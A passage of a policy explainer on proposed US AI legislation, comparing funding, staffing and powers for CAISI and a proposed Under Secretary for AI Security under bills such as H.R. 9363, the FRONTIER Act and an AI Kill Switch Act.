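| AI Kill Switch Act | Issue emergency orders, write shutdown rules, inspect companies | None | None |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Test models with companies' consent | A director and up to 15 highly paid experts | $20 million a year authorised |
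| Great American AI Act (draft) | Test models and license verifiers | Experts at salaries above normal limits | $300 million authorised over three years |

An authorisation permits the U.S. Congress to provide money later, but the agency can't spend anything until Congress passes a separate appropriation. Another bill, H.R. 8516, makes this explicit by creating the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

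H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's experts could earn high executive salaries, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules that kept the committee from exceeding $20 million.

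The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that $15 million is too little for the tasks CAISI already has. An extra $5 million would help, but the bill would also bar CAISI from regulating or enforcing anything, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. CAISI could probably still test a model for the Commerce Secretary. Deciding whether a developer had satisfied an emergency order would look more like enforcement, so someone else might have to do it.

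*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the longer draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, would have authorised $300 million for CAISI over fiscal 2027 to 2029 and allowed higher salaries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The sponsors left that funding out of the FRONTIER Act. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would put CAISI into law and make it easier for federal agencies to hire technical AI experts, but the bill would not create an emergency power.

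An early version of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division, funded partly by fees on developers. Legislators removed the division in August 2024, before sending the bill to the governor.

The U.S. House bill on kill switches would require CISA to write rules and verify shutdowns, although the agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. A company's petition to reconsider an order fails automatically if it goes unanswered, so a staff shortage could leave an order in force that nobody had properly reconsidered. Under the FRONTIER Act, a similar shortage could instead end an order, because a provisional order lapses if the department can't prepare a final one in time.

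### The Under Secretary for AI Security

The FRONTIER Act's most important new post is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official directly, whereas the President normally appoints under secretaries with the Senate's consent. Skipping Senate confirmation could fill the post months sooner, but it would make the Under Secretary more dependent on the Secretary, who might not welcome a warning that the evidence for an emergency order was weak.

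The Under Secretary would have five jobs due 180 days after the U.S. House of Representatives bill became law:

- set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks
- write the licensing rules for independent verification organisations
- define which changes to a model or framework count as significant
- set up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents
- set up another for reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use.

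After that, the office would have to review every report that developers submitted, settle disputes over redactions within 30 days and revisit its framework rules every year. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, but a private verifier would carry them out. The government would therefore need to hire fewer testers, but the office would have few people who could repeat the work.

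The registration fee would not pay for any of this, because the bill limits it to the cost of registering developers. The bill also doesn't specify whether the department could spend the fees without an appropriation, or whether CAISI's staff would join the new office. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the five tasks would be due on 28 August. The next federal budget year would not begin until 1 October, so unless Congress provided money early, the Under Secretary would have to finish the tasks with staff and funds borrowed from the rest of the department.
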